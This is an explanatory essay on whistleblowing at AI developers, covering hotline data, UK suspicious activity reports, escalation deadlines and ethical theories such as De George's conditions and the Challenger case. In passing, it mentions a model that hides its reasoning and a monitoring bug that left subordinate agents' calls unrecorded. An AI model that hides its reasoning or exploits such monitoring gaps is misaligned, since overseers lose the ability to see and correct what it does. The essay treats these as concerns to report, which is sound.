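The largest body of evidence on internal channels comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). A company that runs internal reporting systems gave them records of nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. They found that firms with more reports faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did face them.

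Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 firms, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They measured the change associated with an increase in hotline use of one standard deviation (a measure of how far firms typically are from the average).

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
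|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

These results count against the idea that a busy hotline signals a bad company. If firms received more reports only because they had worse problems, we would expect them to face more lawsuits too. Stubben and Welch think the reports give managers a chance to fix problems before anyone sues.

They may be right, but this is a correlation, and good management could explain both the greater hotline use and the fewer lawsuits. A sensible chief executive might encourage people to use the hotline and also treat customers fairly, in which case the firm would have had few lawsuits even if nobody had called. Firms with weak corporate governance did use their hotlines less, as did firms whose accounts relied more on the kind of estimates that managers can use to make profits look better. Stubben and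 Welch acknowledge that such firms might not promote their hotlines, or that hotlines might stop managers from using estimates this way.

A researcher could separate these explanations by persuading some firms, chosen at random, to promote their hotlines heavily, and comparing their lawsuits with those of the other firms. The existing records can't separate them. They also can't show what legal protection adds, because all of these firms were listed in the United States and so operated under much the same federal rules.

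Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the harm that matters most in AI. According to Speeki's *What's in that whistleblowing report?*, a blog post from a company that sells reporting services, 54.9% of the reports in the study concerned human resources. If a manager harasses someone and the firm ignores her complaint, she may well sue, and a good hotline could prevent that lawsuit. If an unreleased model has a dangerous ability and the developer ignores the person who noticed it, there may be no lawsuit until somebody uses that ability. A developer could therefore reduce its legal bills by resolving workplace disputes well and still handle safety reports badly.

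### Penalties for staying silent

The threat of prosecution also seems to produce a lot of reports. The National Crime Agency received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. That is slightly fewer than in 2021–22 but 87% more than the 463,938 that Simmons & Simmons' *Suspicious Activity Reports* gives for 2017–18. Well over 80% of the 2024–25 reports came from the banking sector, and two came from barristers.

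These reports reached the agency mostly from firms, and they include the bank clerk's internal report to her nominated officer only if he passed it on. The total therefore reflects what officers and their firms do when they face penalties. It doesn't show whether clerks report more because the Proceeds of Crime Act ends their duty once they have told the officer.

In some of the reports, firms request the consent that protects a bank from a laundering charge, which is more like a true safe harbour. These requests rose 154%, from 22,691 in 2017–18 to 57,666 in 2024–25, faster than reports as a whole. Firms may have valued the protection more, or they may have handled more suspicious payments.

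#### How good the reports are

Officers file poor reports to protect themselves, partly because they fear prosecution. The Law Commission (2019) also blamed this defensive reporting on fear of criticism from a regulator and confusion about what the law requires. A group of specialist lawyers complained to the Commission that investigators were trawling through poor material, "allowing the larger fish and their associated predators to escape detection".

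The Commission tested this by reading a sample of 536 requests for consent and 100 ordinary reports. Simmons & Simmons report that the agency needs more information in 12% of requests for consent, and that 10% are "seriously deficient" in the information they provide. Mayer Brown's *UK money laundering and the future of SARs* (2019) gives an estimate, extrapolated from a sample, that firms filed 4,121 unnecessary reports between October 2015 and March 2017.

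The Law Society's *Law Commission review of the suspicious activity report regime* records the Commission's view that large numbers of reports were of limited use. But most of the requests weren't seriously deficient, and even a thin report can be useful if it contains a phone number that turns up in another investigation. Law enforcement agencies told the Commission that the reports were a vital source of intelligence. The Commission recommended keeping the consent system and improving the guidance, and the Home Office's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) accepted 13 of its 19 recommendations at least in part.

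More recent figures on results are moderately encouraging. In its progress report on economic crime, the UK government puts the value of assets denied to suspects through consent requests at £240.1 million in the year to March 2024. The next year it was £383 million, according to the payments news site The Paypers, but over £103 million of that came from one request. Without it, the total would have been about £280 million. The authorities took 2,048 measures against assets that year, or about one for every 28 requests.

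The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* treats an earlier rise in refused requests as a sign that firms were sending better requests. That could be true, but a rise in refusals, like a fall in pilots' reports, could also have other causes. The agency might have become stricter, or criminals might have moved more money.

### How penalties can make reports useless

The economist Előd Takáts explained defensive reporting in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* with a model in which a bank compares the cost of making a report with the fine it risks by keeping quiet. As the fine rises, the bank reports payments that are less and less suspicious, until the authorities can learn very little from a report.

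A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A bank handles 1,000 payments, of which ten are criminal. The staff can sort them only roughly:

- 10 payments look very suspicious, and 5 of them are criminal;
- 100 look a bit odd, and 3 of them are criminal;
- 890 look ordinary, and 2 of them are criminal.

Each report costs the bank £50 to prepare. If the bank doesn't report a payment that turns out to be criminal, it pays a fine. If every crime eventually comes to light, the bank saves money by reporting whenever the chance of a crime, multiplied by the fine, is more than £50. With a fine of £1,000, it reports any payment with more than a 5% chance of being criminal, which means only the ten very suspicious ones.

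The agency that receives the reports can investigate ten payments. If all the reports look alike, it has to choose at random:

| Fine for silence | Chance of crime above which the bank reports | Payments reported | Criminal payments among them | Criminal payments the agency finds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 5% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| £10,000 | 0.5% | 110 | 8 | 0.7 |
| £100,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

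With the highest fine, the bank reports every criminal payment, but the agency finds almost none of them and would do just as well by choosing payments at random. Takáts suggested reducing fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would give them a reason to leave out the weakest ones.

The example assumes that all reports look alike and that the agency can investigate at most ten payments, however many reports it gets. A good reporting system can avoid both problems. A clerk can explain what made her suspicious, so the agency can start with the strongest cases. With more investigators, or software that matches names across reports, the agency would lose less from receiving many weak reports and might even benefit from them.

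The growth in UK reports doesn't prove the model right, because much else has changed since 2017. For example, firms that handle electronic money and payments sent 141,457 reports through the agency's new portal in 2024–25. The reports evidently still contain information, since the government linked them to 36% of the value of assets denied to suspects in the year to March 2023. The UK seems to fall in the middle rows of the table, with reports that contain more noise than necessary but are far from a random list.

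### What an AI developer could borrow

Immunity for honest mistakes looks like the easiest of these incentives to copy. In the earlier example, an engineer sets up a safety test wrongly and the model reaches computers outside the company. Retaliation protection may not help her much, because her employer could say it was disciplining her for the mistake and not for the report. A developer could promise, as the FAA does, not to punish an inadvertent error that someone reports within ten days. It would lose little by this, since it would usually rather know about the open connection than fire the person who left it open.

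A shared system like NASA's would be more valuable but harder to build. Developers could learn from reports of each other's near misses, just as a report of the first crew's mistake could have saved the TWA flight. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others, but there are only a few frontier developers. If a report describes an unusual training method, competitors may recognise the company. The people running the system might have to delay publication or leave out details, which would make the warning less useful.

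The small number of staff also makes it harder to learn from the reports. NASA can notice when dozens of crews have trouble with the same landing approach, but an AI developer might receive a single report about a model that hides its reasoning, from the only person who has studied that model closely. It would be a mistake to treat that report as weaker evidence just because nobody else has reported the problem.

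Penalties for silence would be riskier. Researchers work every day with models that might be dangerous, and if they faced prosecution for missing a danger, they could protect themselves by reporting every odd transcript. A few hundred researchers couldn't produce close to 866,616 reports, but each report might take a specialist several days to check, and the best specialists are often busy testing the next model. A developer could reduce this problem by asking each reporter how likely the danger is, what evidence would change her mind, and how soon someone needs to act. Her answers would help the designated officer rank the reports, which the agency in the example couldn't do.

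These incentives will do little if employees expect nothing to happen after they report, and the survey that Ganz and Koch cite suggests that some already expect the government not to act. Immunity and job protection make speaking up less risky, but an employee who sees no benefit may still decide it isn't worth a difficult conversation.

A discharge rule could increase or reduce reporting, and none of these studies tests one. An engineer may be more willing to report a concern if she only has to write one email and doesn't expect months of arguing. But the rule might also teach her to stop paying attention after she reports, and so never notice that the promised fix didn't work. Feldman and Lobel's result about money is a reason not to guess at the overall effect, because it shows that an incentive that seems helpful can put people off.

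A developer could test this cheaply by describing the same worrying test result to several hundred engineers and randomly assigning each engineer one of two reporting policies. Under the first, telling the designated officer would complete their responsibility. Under the second, they would also have to check after 30 days that the officer had acted. The developer could then ask whether they would report the result, how sure they would need to be first, and what they would do if they heard nothing back. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, so a better test would be to try the two policies in different departments and have someone outside the company judge the reports without knowing which policy applied.

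## Do concerns stall in internal channels, and what prevents it?

Reports stall inside companies, though nobody knows how often. The best figures come from people who sought help, and they suggest that whether a report stalls depends heavily on who receives it. Deadlines are easier to write into a policy, but a company can meet a deadline without fixing the reported problem.

### How a report gets stuck

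Suppose an engineer at an AI developer discovers that the company's monitoring software doesn't record the work its AI agents hand over to other agents. She tells the designated officer. Nobody has to be dishonest for her report to go nowhere:

- The officer approved the monitoring plan himself and finds it easy to believe that the gap is harmless.
- He has thirty older reports to deal with.
- He is a lawyer and can't judge the problem, so he asks the team that built the software, who assure him that it works.
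- He sees the danger but can't make busy engineers postpone a launch to fix it.
- He forwards her report to two teams, and each assumes that the other is working on it.

An engineer could often get a stalled report moving again by asking about it. But if she hears nothing, she may assume someone is handling it, and if the rules end her duty once she reports, she has one less reason to ask.

The person who receives a report can have a conflict of interest because of their job, even if they have nothing personal to hide. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises employees to be wary of internal channels, especially where a legal department handles the reports. In a passage AIWI quotes, it warns that company lawyers are "required to act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower." A lawyer could protect the company from a lawsuit and still leave the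 monitoring gap open.

Backlogs build up quickly. If five reports arrive each month and the officer can finish four, twelve are waiting by the end of the year, and a new report waits three months. The company can fix this by hiring another investigator, if it can find one who understands the models.

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a bug at Anthropic much like the engineer's. It left the calls of some subordinate agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). If an employee had reported the same bug to an officer with a three-month backlog, the report would have waited about three months for a fix that took less than a day.

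### What happens after the first report

The most detailed figures come from Public Concern at Work, a British charity with a confidential advice line for whistleblowers. For *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), the charity and the University of Greenwich coded its advisers' notes on 1,000 callers from 2009 and 2010 to record what each caller thought the employer had done after each attempt to raise the concern.

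| Attempt | Cases with this information | Nothing done | Investigation the caller distrusted | Investigation the caller trusted | Wrongdoing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 637 | 74% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Second | 309 | 63% | 12% | 19% | 6% |
| Third | 71 | 44% | 18% | 34% | 4% |

Persistence seems to help people get an investigation, though those who raise a concern three times may also have had stronger evidence from the start. Of the callers who had raised a concern, 83% had done so only once or twice by the time they called, although some probably tried again afterwards.

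Callers who tried again also risked worse treatment. Among those who described how management had actually treated them, 24% lost their jobs after the first attempt and 32% after the third. The share formally punished short of dismissal, such as by demotion or suspension, rose from 33% to 50%.

Sixty per cent of callers mentioned no response from management, good or bad. That is a large share, even though some of them may have had a reply that the adviser didn't write down, because the notes were for giving advice and not for research.

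These figures almost certainly exaggerate the problem, since someone whose manager promptly fixes a fault has no reason to call an advice line. According to the Regional Anti-Corruption Initiative's *UK: Half of whistleblowers 'dismissed or forced to resign'*, the charity also surveyed more than 2,000 working adults. Of those who called themselves whistleblowers, 52% said their employer had denied or ignored the concern, and 33% said it had reacted positively. These results are better than the advice line's but still poor. They may also overstate the problem, because people whose concerns were handled well might not think of themselves as whistleblowers.

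A stalled concern can also make progress later. The charity knew what happened to the wrongdoing in only 39 cases, and in 21 of those it had stopped.

#### Who received the report

Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, looked more closely at the 868 callers who had already raised their concern with someone. They counted a result as positive if the wrongdoing stopped or the caller trusted the investigation. On the first attempt, the results depended heavily on the recipient:

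| First recipient | Cases | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 349 | 10.9% |
| Higher management | 153 | 20.3% |
| Specialist channel, such as audit, compliance or a hotline | 21 | 38.1% |
| Regulator | 19 | 52.6% |

The last two rows rest on about twenty cases each, and people may save their best-documented concerns for a regulator. But the pattern makes sense, because a line manager is the person most likely to have caused the problem or to need permission to fix it. Callers seemed to notice this. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that they tended to look for a more independent recipient at each new attempt. Those who went outside the organisation generally did so after two or even three attempts inside it.

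Most people who reached a specialist channel had already told a manager. An anonymous hotline therefore often can't hide who is complaining, and Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise the people who run such channels to assume that others know who it is. An AI developer that offers an anonymous line could tell staff who want anonymity to use it before they discuss the problem with their manager.

By the third attempt, a quarter of callers were using a grievance procedure, which is meant for complaints about one's own treatment. An employee has to prove a grievance, but a whistleblower is a witness and shouldn't have to prove anything. A concern can also stall this way because the company investigates whether it treated the engineer fairly, and nobody looks at the monitoring software.

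#### What hotline records add

Company records are more encouraging. NAVEX, which sells hotline and case-management systems, publishes an annual benchmark from its customers' data. The latest edition covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations that each received at least ten (Morrison, 2026, *Benchmarking*). NAVEX says the median organisation received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees (*2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights*, 2026). At that rate, a developer with 4,000 employees would receive about 66 a year.

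NAVEX's *Case closure times are increasing* reports that the median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28. Investigators substantiated 44% of reports, according to NAVEX, slightly below the previous year's record. Retaliation reports took a median of 35 days to close, and investigators substantiated a smaller share of them than in 2024.

A median of four weeks to close a case is respectable, but a case can be closed without the problem being resolved. This happened at Danske Bank, where the auditors agreed that the bank had investigated everything Howard Wilkinson had alleged. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and these probably include many of the hardest. Most hotline reports are about workplace matters, and an investigator who can settle an expenses dispute in four weeks might need much longer to find out whether a model is hiding its reasoning.

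### Does reporting internally invite retaliation?

An employee may also not follow up on her report because she fears losing her job. AIWI warns AI staff that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

The figure comes from a working paper by Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, and staff at his law firm, according to PR Newswire's *Vast majority of corporate whistleblower retaliation cases stem from internal disclosures* (2024). In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues report that they read decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts and found 102 in which the record showed whom the employee had told. In 91% of these the employee had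 reported only inside the company, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% to both. In 19 cases the retaliation was ruled illegal, and in 18 of those the employee had reported only internally.

The numbers are accurate, but they don't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting to the government. Suppose 900 employees report internally, 100 report to the government, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters then make up 90% of the victims, even though both routes are equally risky. To compare the risks, we need to know how many people use each route.

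The real proportions may be close to those in the example. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite an Australian study of public servants in which 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% stayed there. Finance may be different, since about a fifth of 300 British financial workers who called the advice line went to a regulator before their employer, according to The Global Legal Post's *Financial whistleblowers 'not being listened to'*. If American financial employees behave more like those callers, a 91% share would look more worrying.

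Kohn and colleagues could still be right about the danger. An employer can't punish someone for a report it never hears about, and they suggest that anonymous reporting to the government has helped protect people who use it. But the 90% figure doesn't show that an engineer's own chance of retaliation is high, or even that it would fall if she reported outside the company.

### More reports or more follow-up?

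A discharge rule might encourage more people to report and make them less likely to follow up. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the company fixes what it hears about. A simple formula gives the share of all concerns that somebody resolves:

share resolved = r × [q + (1 − q) × e × s]

Here r is the chance that an employee reports a concern internally, and q is the chance that the company then fixes it. If the company doesn't fix it, she reports it to an outside body with probability e, and that body acts with probability s.

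These numbers are invented. Suppose the outside body acts on half the reports it receives, so s is 50%. Without a discharge rule, employees report 40% of their concerns and take 30% of the unresolved ones outside. With the rule, they report 70% but take only 5% of the unresolved ones outside.

If the company fixes half of the concerns it hears about, the rule is a clear success. Without the rule, employees report 40 of 100 concerns and the company fixes 20. Employees take six of the 20 unfixed concerns outside, which resolves three more, for a total of 23. With the rule, they report 70 and the company fixes 35, while going outside resolves about one more, for a total of about 36.

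| Share of reported concerns the company fixes (q) | Resolved without the rule | Resolved with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 36% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

At a company that fixes only one in ten, the rule does slightly more harm than good. The break-even point is about 12%.

On these numbers, the rule is worth having except at the worst companies, where it does little harm. But the same company may fix some problems well and others badly, replacing a broken lock the same day but resisting any report that would delay its best model. If it fixes half of the everyday concerns and a tenth of those that threaten a launch, the rule will improve its annual statistics by raising the total number of concerns resolved, even though fewer of the launch-threatening ones will be.

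The value of q is hard to estimate. Line managers achieved a positive result for 10.9% of the advice line's callers, just below the break-even point, but that sample over-represents failures. NAVEX's 44% is far above that point, but it measures the share of reports that investigators found to be true, and nobody knows how many of those problems the companies then fixed.

The formula also assumes that the rule doesn't change q. The rule might raise q, since an officer who hears from more people can combine more evidence. But it could also lower q, because more reports could mean a longer backlog, and an officer who knows that employees won't check on him may not try as hard. If the rule reduced q from 50% to below about 31%, its whole benefit would disappear.

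The formula also leaves out employees who go straight to a regulator, employees who persuade the company on a second or third attempt, and the time taken up by false alarms. It counts a fix made after the harm as equal to one made before it, which would be a serious mistake if the concern were about releasing a dangerous model.

### What keeps a report moving

#### Replies that say something

California's SB 53 and the EU whistleblower directive both require companies to reply to some people who report concerns by a deadline. This addresses the problem of reports going unanswered and gives the employee a natural time to ask questions. But a company can meet most deadlines by sending the same vague letter each time.

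A better policy would require each reply to name the person now responsible and give their decisions so far and the date of their next step. The case would stay open until the company had fixed the problem, rejected the concern with reasons, or passed it on. An officer could still write an empty reply, but an auditor would notice it more easily.

Companies can also follow up after they close a case. AIWI notes that OpenAI does this 30 to 45 days after closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment. The same follow-up would be useful for safety concerns. The engineer could check whether the software now records the delegated work, and she may be one of the few people who would know where to look.

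In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) also argues that an imagined government project to build very powerful AI should have a dissent channel that resolves concerns as well as receives them. She recommends that surrogates represent dissenters so that the dissenters can remain anonymous. A surrogate could keep asking awkward questions for months without exposing the engineer who raised the concern, and wouldn't depend on the people being questioned for a promotion.

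#### A second recipient and the board

A second recipient helps if the officer has a conflict of interest, is overworked or is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would send information about dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. One of her models is an American system from 1959 that delivered each urgent intelligence message to all its recipients at once. According to a declassified CIA report she cites, the system cut their delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

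Sending a concern to more people can also make matters worse, because each recipient may assume that another is acting. Wilkinson emailed four people. A company can avoid this by making one recipient responsible for answering and having another, who doesn't work for the first, check on a fixed date that the answer was given.

Directors can do some of this checking if they see the right information. They learn very little from a count of reports received. A list of every safety concern open for more than 60 days, with the reporter's own words and the reason for the delay, would be much harder to ignore. It would also show them when the officer lacks the power to get something fixed, which he might be reluctant to admit. But directors want successful launches too, and they usually have to rely on managers to explain what a technical report means.

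#### An outside route that opens with time

If nobody inside acts, the concern has to reach someone outside, and a time limit can determine when. For example, auditors who find an illegal act must sometimes report it to the board first and then, after one business day, to the SEC.

The SEC uses longer periods in its reward programme, which pays people whose information leads to large penalties. It has two 120-day rules, and they work in opposite directions:

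- An employee who reports internally first keeps her place in line if she goes to the SEC within 120 days, so she can give the company nearly four months to act.
- Directors, officers, compliance staff and internal auditors generally can't claim a reward for what they learn through the company's own reporting system. They can if 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their supervisor. They needn't wait if they reasonably believe that the SEC must know in order to prevent substantial financial harm, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

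Neither rule requires anyone to report, and an employee may go to the SEC immediately. Kohn and colleagues point out that she can qualify for a reward without reporting internally.

The rule for compliance staff is more unusual because it gives the recipient of a report another place to take it when superiors won't listen. That would help an officer who understands the danger but has no power to act. But an officer who hopes for a reward might be less eager for the company to solve the problem before day 120.

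For AI, 120 days would often be too long, because a developer could test and release a model in that time. A sensible limit would expire after a fixed number of days or shortly before the release, whichever came first.

In the invented example, a time limit could preserve much of the benefit of a discharge rule. Suppose the engineer's duty ended only if the company gave her a proper answer by a deadline. This might raise internal reporting to 65%, slightly less than a simple discharge rule would, but keep the chance of going outside the company at 30%. Then 37% of concerns would be resolved at the better company and 15% at the worse one, both higher than under either of the other arrangements.

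#### Escalation in tiers

Charnock and colleagues propose escalation in tiers for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access much like an employee's. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more. The findings would travel as follows:

1. The evaluators share them with a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must answer for the company's response.
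2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
3. Particularly serious ones go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to deal with them.

Charnock and colleagues give good reasons for not stopping at the first tier, the senior employee, who may want to play down an expensive finding or may not have enough authority to make the company act. The board, the second tier, is an improvement only if it is independent and can compel a response. They recommend that developers adopt these two tiers now and add the government later, because external escalation may be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary.

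They don't specify what makes a concern serious enough to escalate. A time limit would partly settle this, since people can agree that a concern has been open for 45 days even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

The proposal covers findings by evaluators, so an engineer couldn't use it for her own report. But evaluators who stayed all year could help her by testing whether a promised fix works. They might also hear about stalled concerns when they interview staff. This would help an employee whose report has been ignored, but Charnock and colleagues list it as a difficulty, because staff may reveal concerns they haven't raised with management and that fall outside the assessment. They also warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators.

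#### The case against going outside

Companies can reasonably object that a time limit will send unfinished investigations to the government. Half of the cases at a typical NAVEX customer take longer than about four weeks, so a 28-day limit would let employees go to the government in many cases where nothing had gone wrong with the investigation. The agency would receive weak reports, and investigators might rush. The limit could allow one extension if the officer explained in writing why he needed it, except where the danger was imminent.

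Raising a concern with the company first may also make a later outside report more effective. Among the advice line's callers, 42% of those who went to a regulator first said the regulator did nothing, compared with 28% of those who went to one on their third attempt. These groups had only 19 and 18 cases, respectively, so the evidence is weak. An employee who can show what she told the company and how it answered gives a regulator more evidence to use.

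Secrets are harder to handle, because a report about a model's weapons knowledge could be dangerous if it leaked, and a government inbox isn't perfectly secure. But the engineer can leave out the dangerous details and tell the agency only that a certain test exists, when the company ran it, and who has the results. The agency can then ask for the results securely. Embedded evaluators could also read them on the developer's own computers, so that nothing had to leave the building.

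Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to be less willing to host evaluators who can go to the government. That is a serious obstacle for a voluntary scheme. It matters less for employees, because a developer can turn evaluators away but can't build its models without staff.

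## When may an employee stop after reporting internally?

A policy can set the date from which an employee may take her concern outside the company, but she still has to decide whether she ought to. Under most of the main philosophical theories, she may stop if someone has properly considered her warning and given her good reasons for rejecting it. The theories differ more on what she ought to do if nobody answers.

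### The night before the Challenger launch

Philosophers often test their views on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*, he began working to improve the seals in 1985 and was frustrated by slow progress and management's lack of attention.

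NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, in unusually cold weather. The evening before, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), because the company had no experience of colder flights. A more senior executive, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and his colleague Allan McDonald argued for hours to delay the launch, according to Ethics Alarms' *Catching Up*, but NASA and then Thiokol overruled them. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

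Boisjoly had warned people who could have stopped the launch, and they had heard him out, but he hadn't gone to the press. A blogger at Ethics Alarms at first thought that Boisjoly had done what his duties demanded, but changed his mind in *Ethics Quiz* (2016). He argued that anyone as certain as Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, who had told his wife that the shuttle would blow up, should have gone to a reporter or on television. He thought NASA wouldn't have dared to launch after that.

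He may be right about NASA, but the engineers would have needed to persuade a newsroom overnight that the failure of rubber seals was about to kill seven people. Boisjoly himself later endorsed Adolph Ackerman's 1967 advice that engineers should tell what they know through normal channels first and, "when these fail, through whatever avenues we can find."

### De George's five conditions

Richard De George's conditions for going public are the standard framework in business ethics, according to The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing*. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces an early version, which De George offered as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They are morally permitted to go public about a product's safety if:

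1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns;
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They are morally obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong;
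5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Under De George's criteria, an employee who has told only her manager isn't yet permitted to go public. One who has taken her concern to the board may still stop there if her evidence is weak or the public couldn't do much about it. De George sets a high bar for a duty to go public, which makes sense given how much she could suffer for it. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that whistleblowers get demoted, bullied, fired and even imprisoned, and asks whether we should therefore regard whistleblowing as beyond the call of duty.

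De George's conditions give an odd result for Boisjoly. Read literally, they didn't even permit him to call a reporter, because he hadn't gone to Thiokol's board, though he had only one night to do so. TU Delft's teaching material on engineering ethics has a more sensible version, which requires an employee to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. Boisjoly could easily have met that requirement.

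Boisjoly probably still had no duty to call a journalist. Mason later defended the decision partly by saying that nobody could quantify how long the O-rings took to seal at different temperatures, and an impartial observer might have hesitated for the same reason. Boisjoly also lacked strong evidence that a journalist could stop the launch by morning.

The list also has a loophole. Exhausting the internal channels is one of the conditions for having a duty to go public, so an employee could avoid that duty by never taking her concern past her manager. De George needs a separate duty to keep pressing the concern inside the company, which the five conditions don't include.

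### Davis on complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. He finds three paradoxes in it:

- **Burden.** We normally think people must prevent harm to strangers when they can do so at modest cost, but whistleblowers often lose their careers.
- **Missing harm.** Some whistleblowers expose serious wrongs, such as deception, that don't threaten the kind of harm the theory requires.
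- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm. Boisjoly is famous largely for testifying to the presidential commission on the disaster, when the crew were already dead.

Davis proposes that the duty comes from an employee's own part in the wrong. Roughly, she must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, it is doing something seriously wrong, and her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. She must be justified in believing this, and her belief must be true. She doesn't have to show that speaking will prevent anything.

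This theory accounts well for Boisjoly's testimony. If he had kept quiet while others gave the commission a misleading account, he would have helped them mislead it, even though he could no longer save anyone. The theory's implications for the night before the launch are less clear. His work on the boosters contributed to the launch in one sense, but he also spent the evening trying to stop it, and it's hard to say how much a person must dissent before they are no longer complicit in a wrong.

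Employees of AI developers face the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer emails the designated officer to say a model is too dangerous to release, then spends the next month making it faster for the release. If the release is wrong, she is still contributing to it despite her report. Even resigning may not end her contribution, because the company can keep using her code.

Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis's paradoxes rest on misreadings of the theory and of the famous cases. His own theory has a more serious problem with employees who know about a danger but have no part in it. An engineer who works on an unrelated product might come across the alarming test results in a shared folder. She isn't complicit in the release, so she has no duty to speak under Davis's theory, although she may be as able as anyone to save the people at risk. De George's conditions apply to her just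 as they do to the model's developers.

### Members of an organisation, and many hands

Ceva and Bocchiola think the answer depends on what kind of act whistleblowing is. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), they argue that individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think whistleblowing is a duty when it is an organisational practice through which members hold their institution to account. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they suggest using both ideas together, so that whistleblowing can be an extraordinary act of conscience in one case and an ordinary part of the job in another.

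Bocchiola and Ceva (2021) argue in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* that an institution's members have the main responsibility for noticing and correcting its failures. On this view, reporting a concern is rather like reviewing a colleague's code. The officer who receives reports is also a member, so he is answerable for how he uses his position. If he ignores a report, that is another failure, which the employee has reason to report as well.

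When the institution can't correct itself, outsiders may have to help. Ceva and Mokrosinska argue in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media* (2022) that every member of a well-ordered society may be called on to help correct an institutional failure. Who is best placed to do so depends on the circumstances, they argue, and it could be a journalist. Their example is Edward Snowden, who told co-workers about secret government surveillance and went to newspapers when nobody listened.

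The theory mainly concerns public institutions, and it's less obvious that staff at a private AI company owe the public the same kind of accountability. Some philosophers resist the theory even for governments. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* defends whistleblowing only as a last resort, and points out that people at different levels of a hierarchy have different amounts of power to stop a wrong.

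The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson rejected the idea that only the person at the top is responsible. He also rejected holding the group responsible as a whole, which can leave no individual to blame. He looked instead at what each person did, knew and was free to do.

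On that approach, Lund, Mason and the NASA officials must each answer for their own part in the Challenger launch. Boisjoly's objections count heavily in his favour, but he couldn't clear himself just by blaming his managers, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. Similarly, when an employee reports a concern to a designated officer, the officer becomes responsible for how he handles it, but the employee may still be responsible for what she does next.

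### Why an internal report might be enough

Because the officer hears from several teams, he may know that one of them explained a researcher's alarming transcript last month. The researcher then has good reason to think his judgement is better than hers, even if he can't show her everything.

Large organisations also need a way to end arguments. If 500 engineers each had to keep contesting every decision until they agreed with it, the company would struggle to release anything, including a security fix. Giving someone the job of deciding lets the others get on with their work.

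Going public can also spread dangerous information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example from the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. An engineer who published a transcript showing how a model had helped to design a pathogen would take a similar risk, and couldn't withdraw it afterwards.

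The magazine's decision illustrates what Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the person with the most favorable view of it decides for everybody. Suppose publishing a document would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each person who could publish it honestly estimates that value, with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

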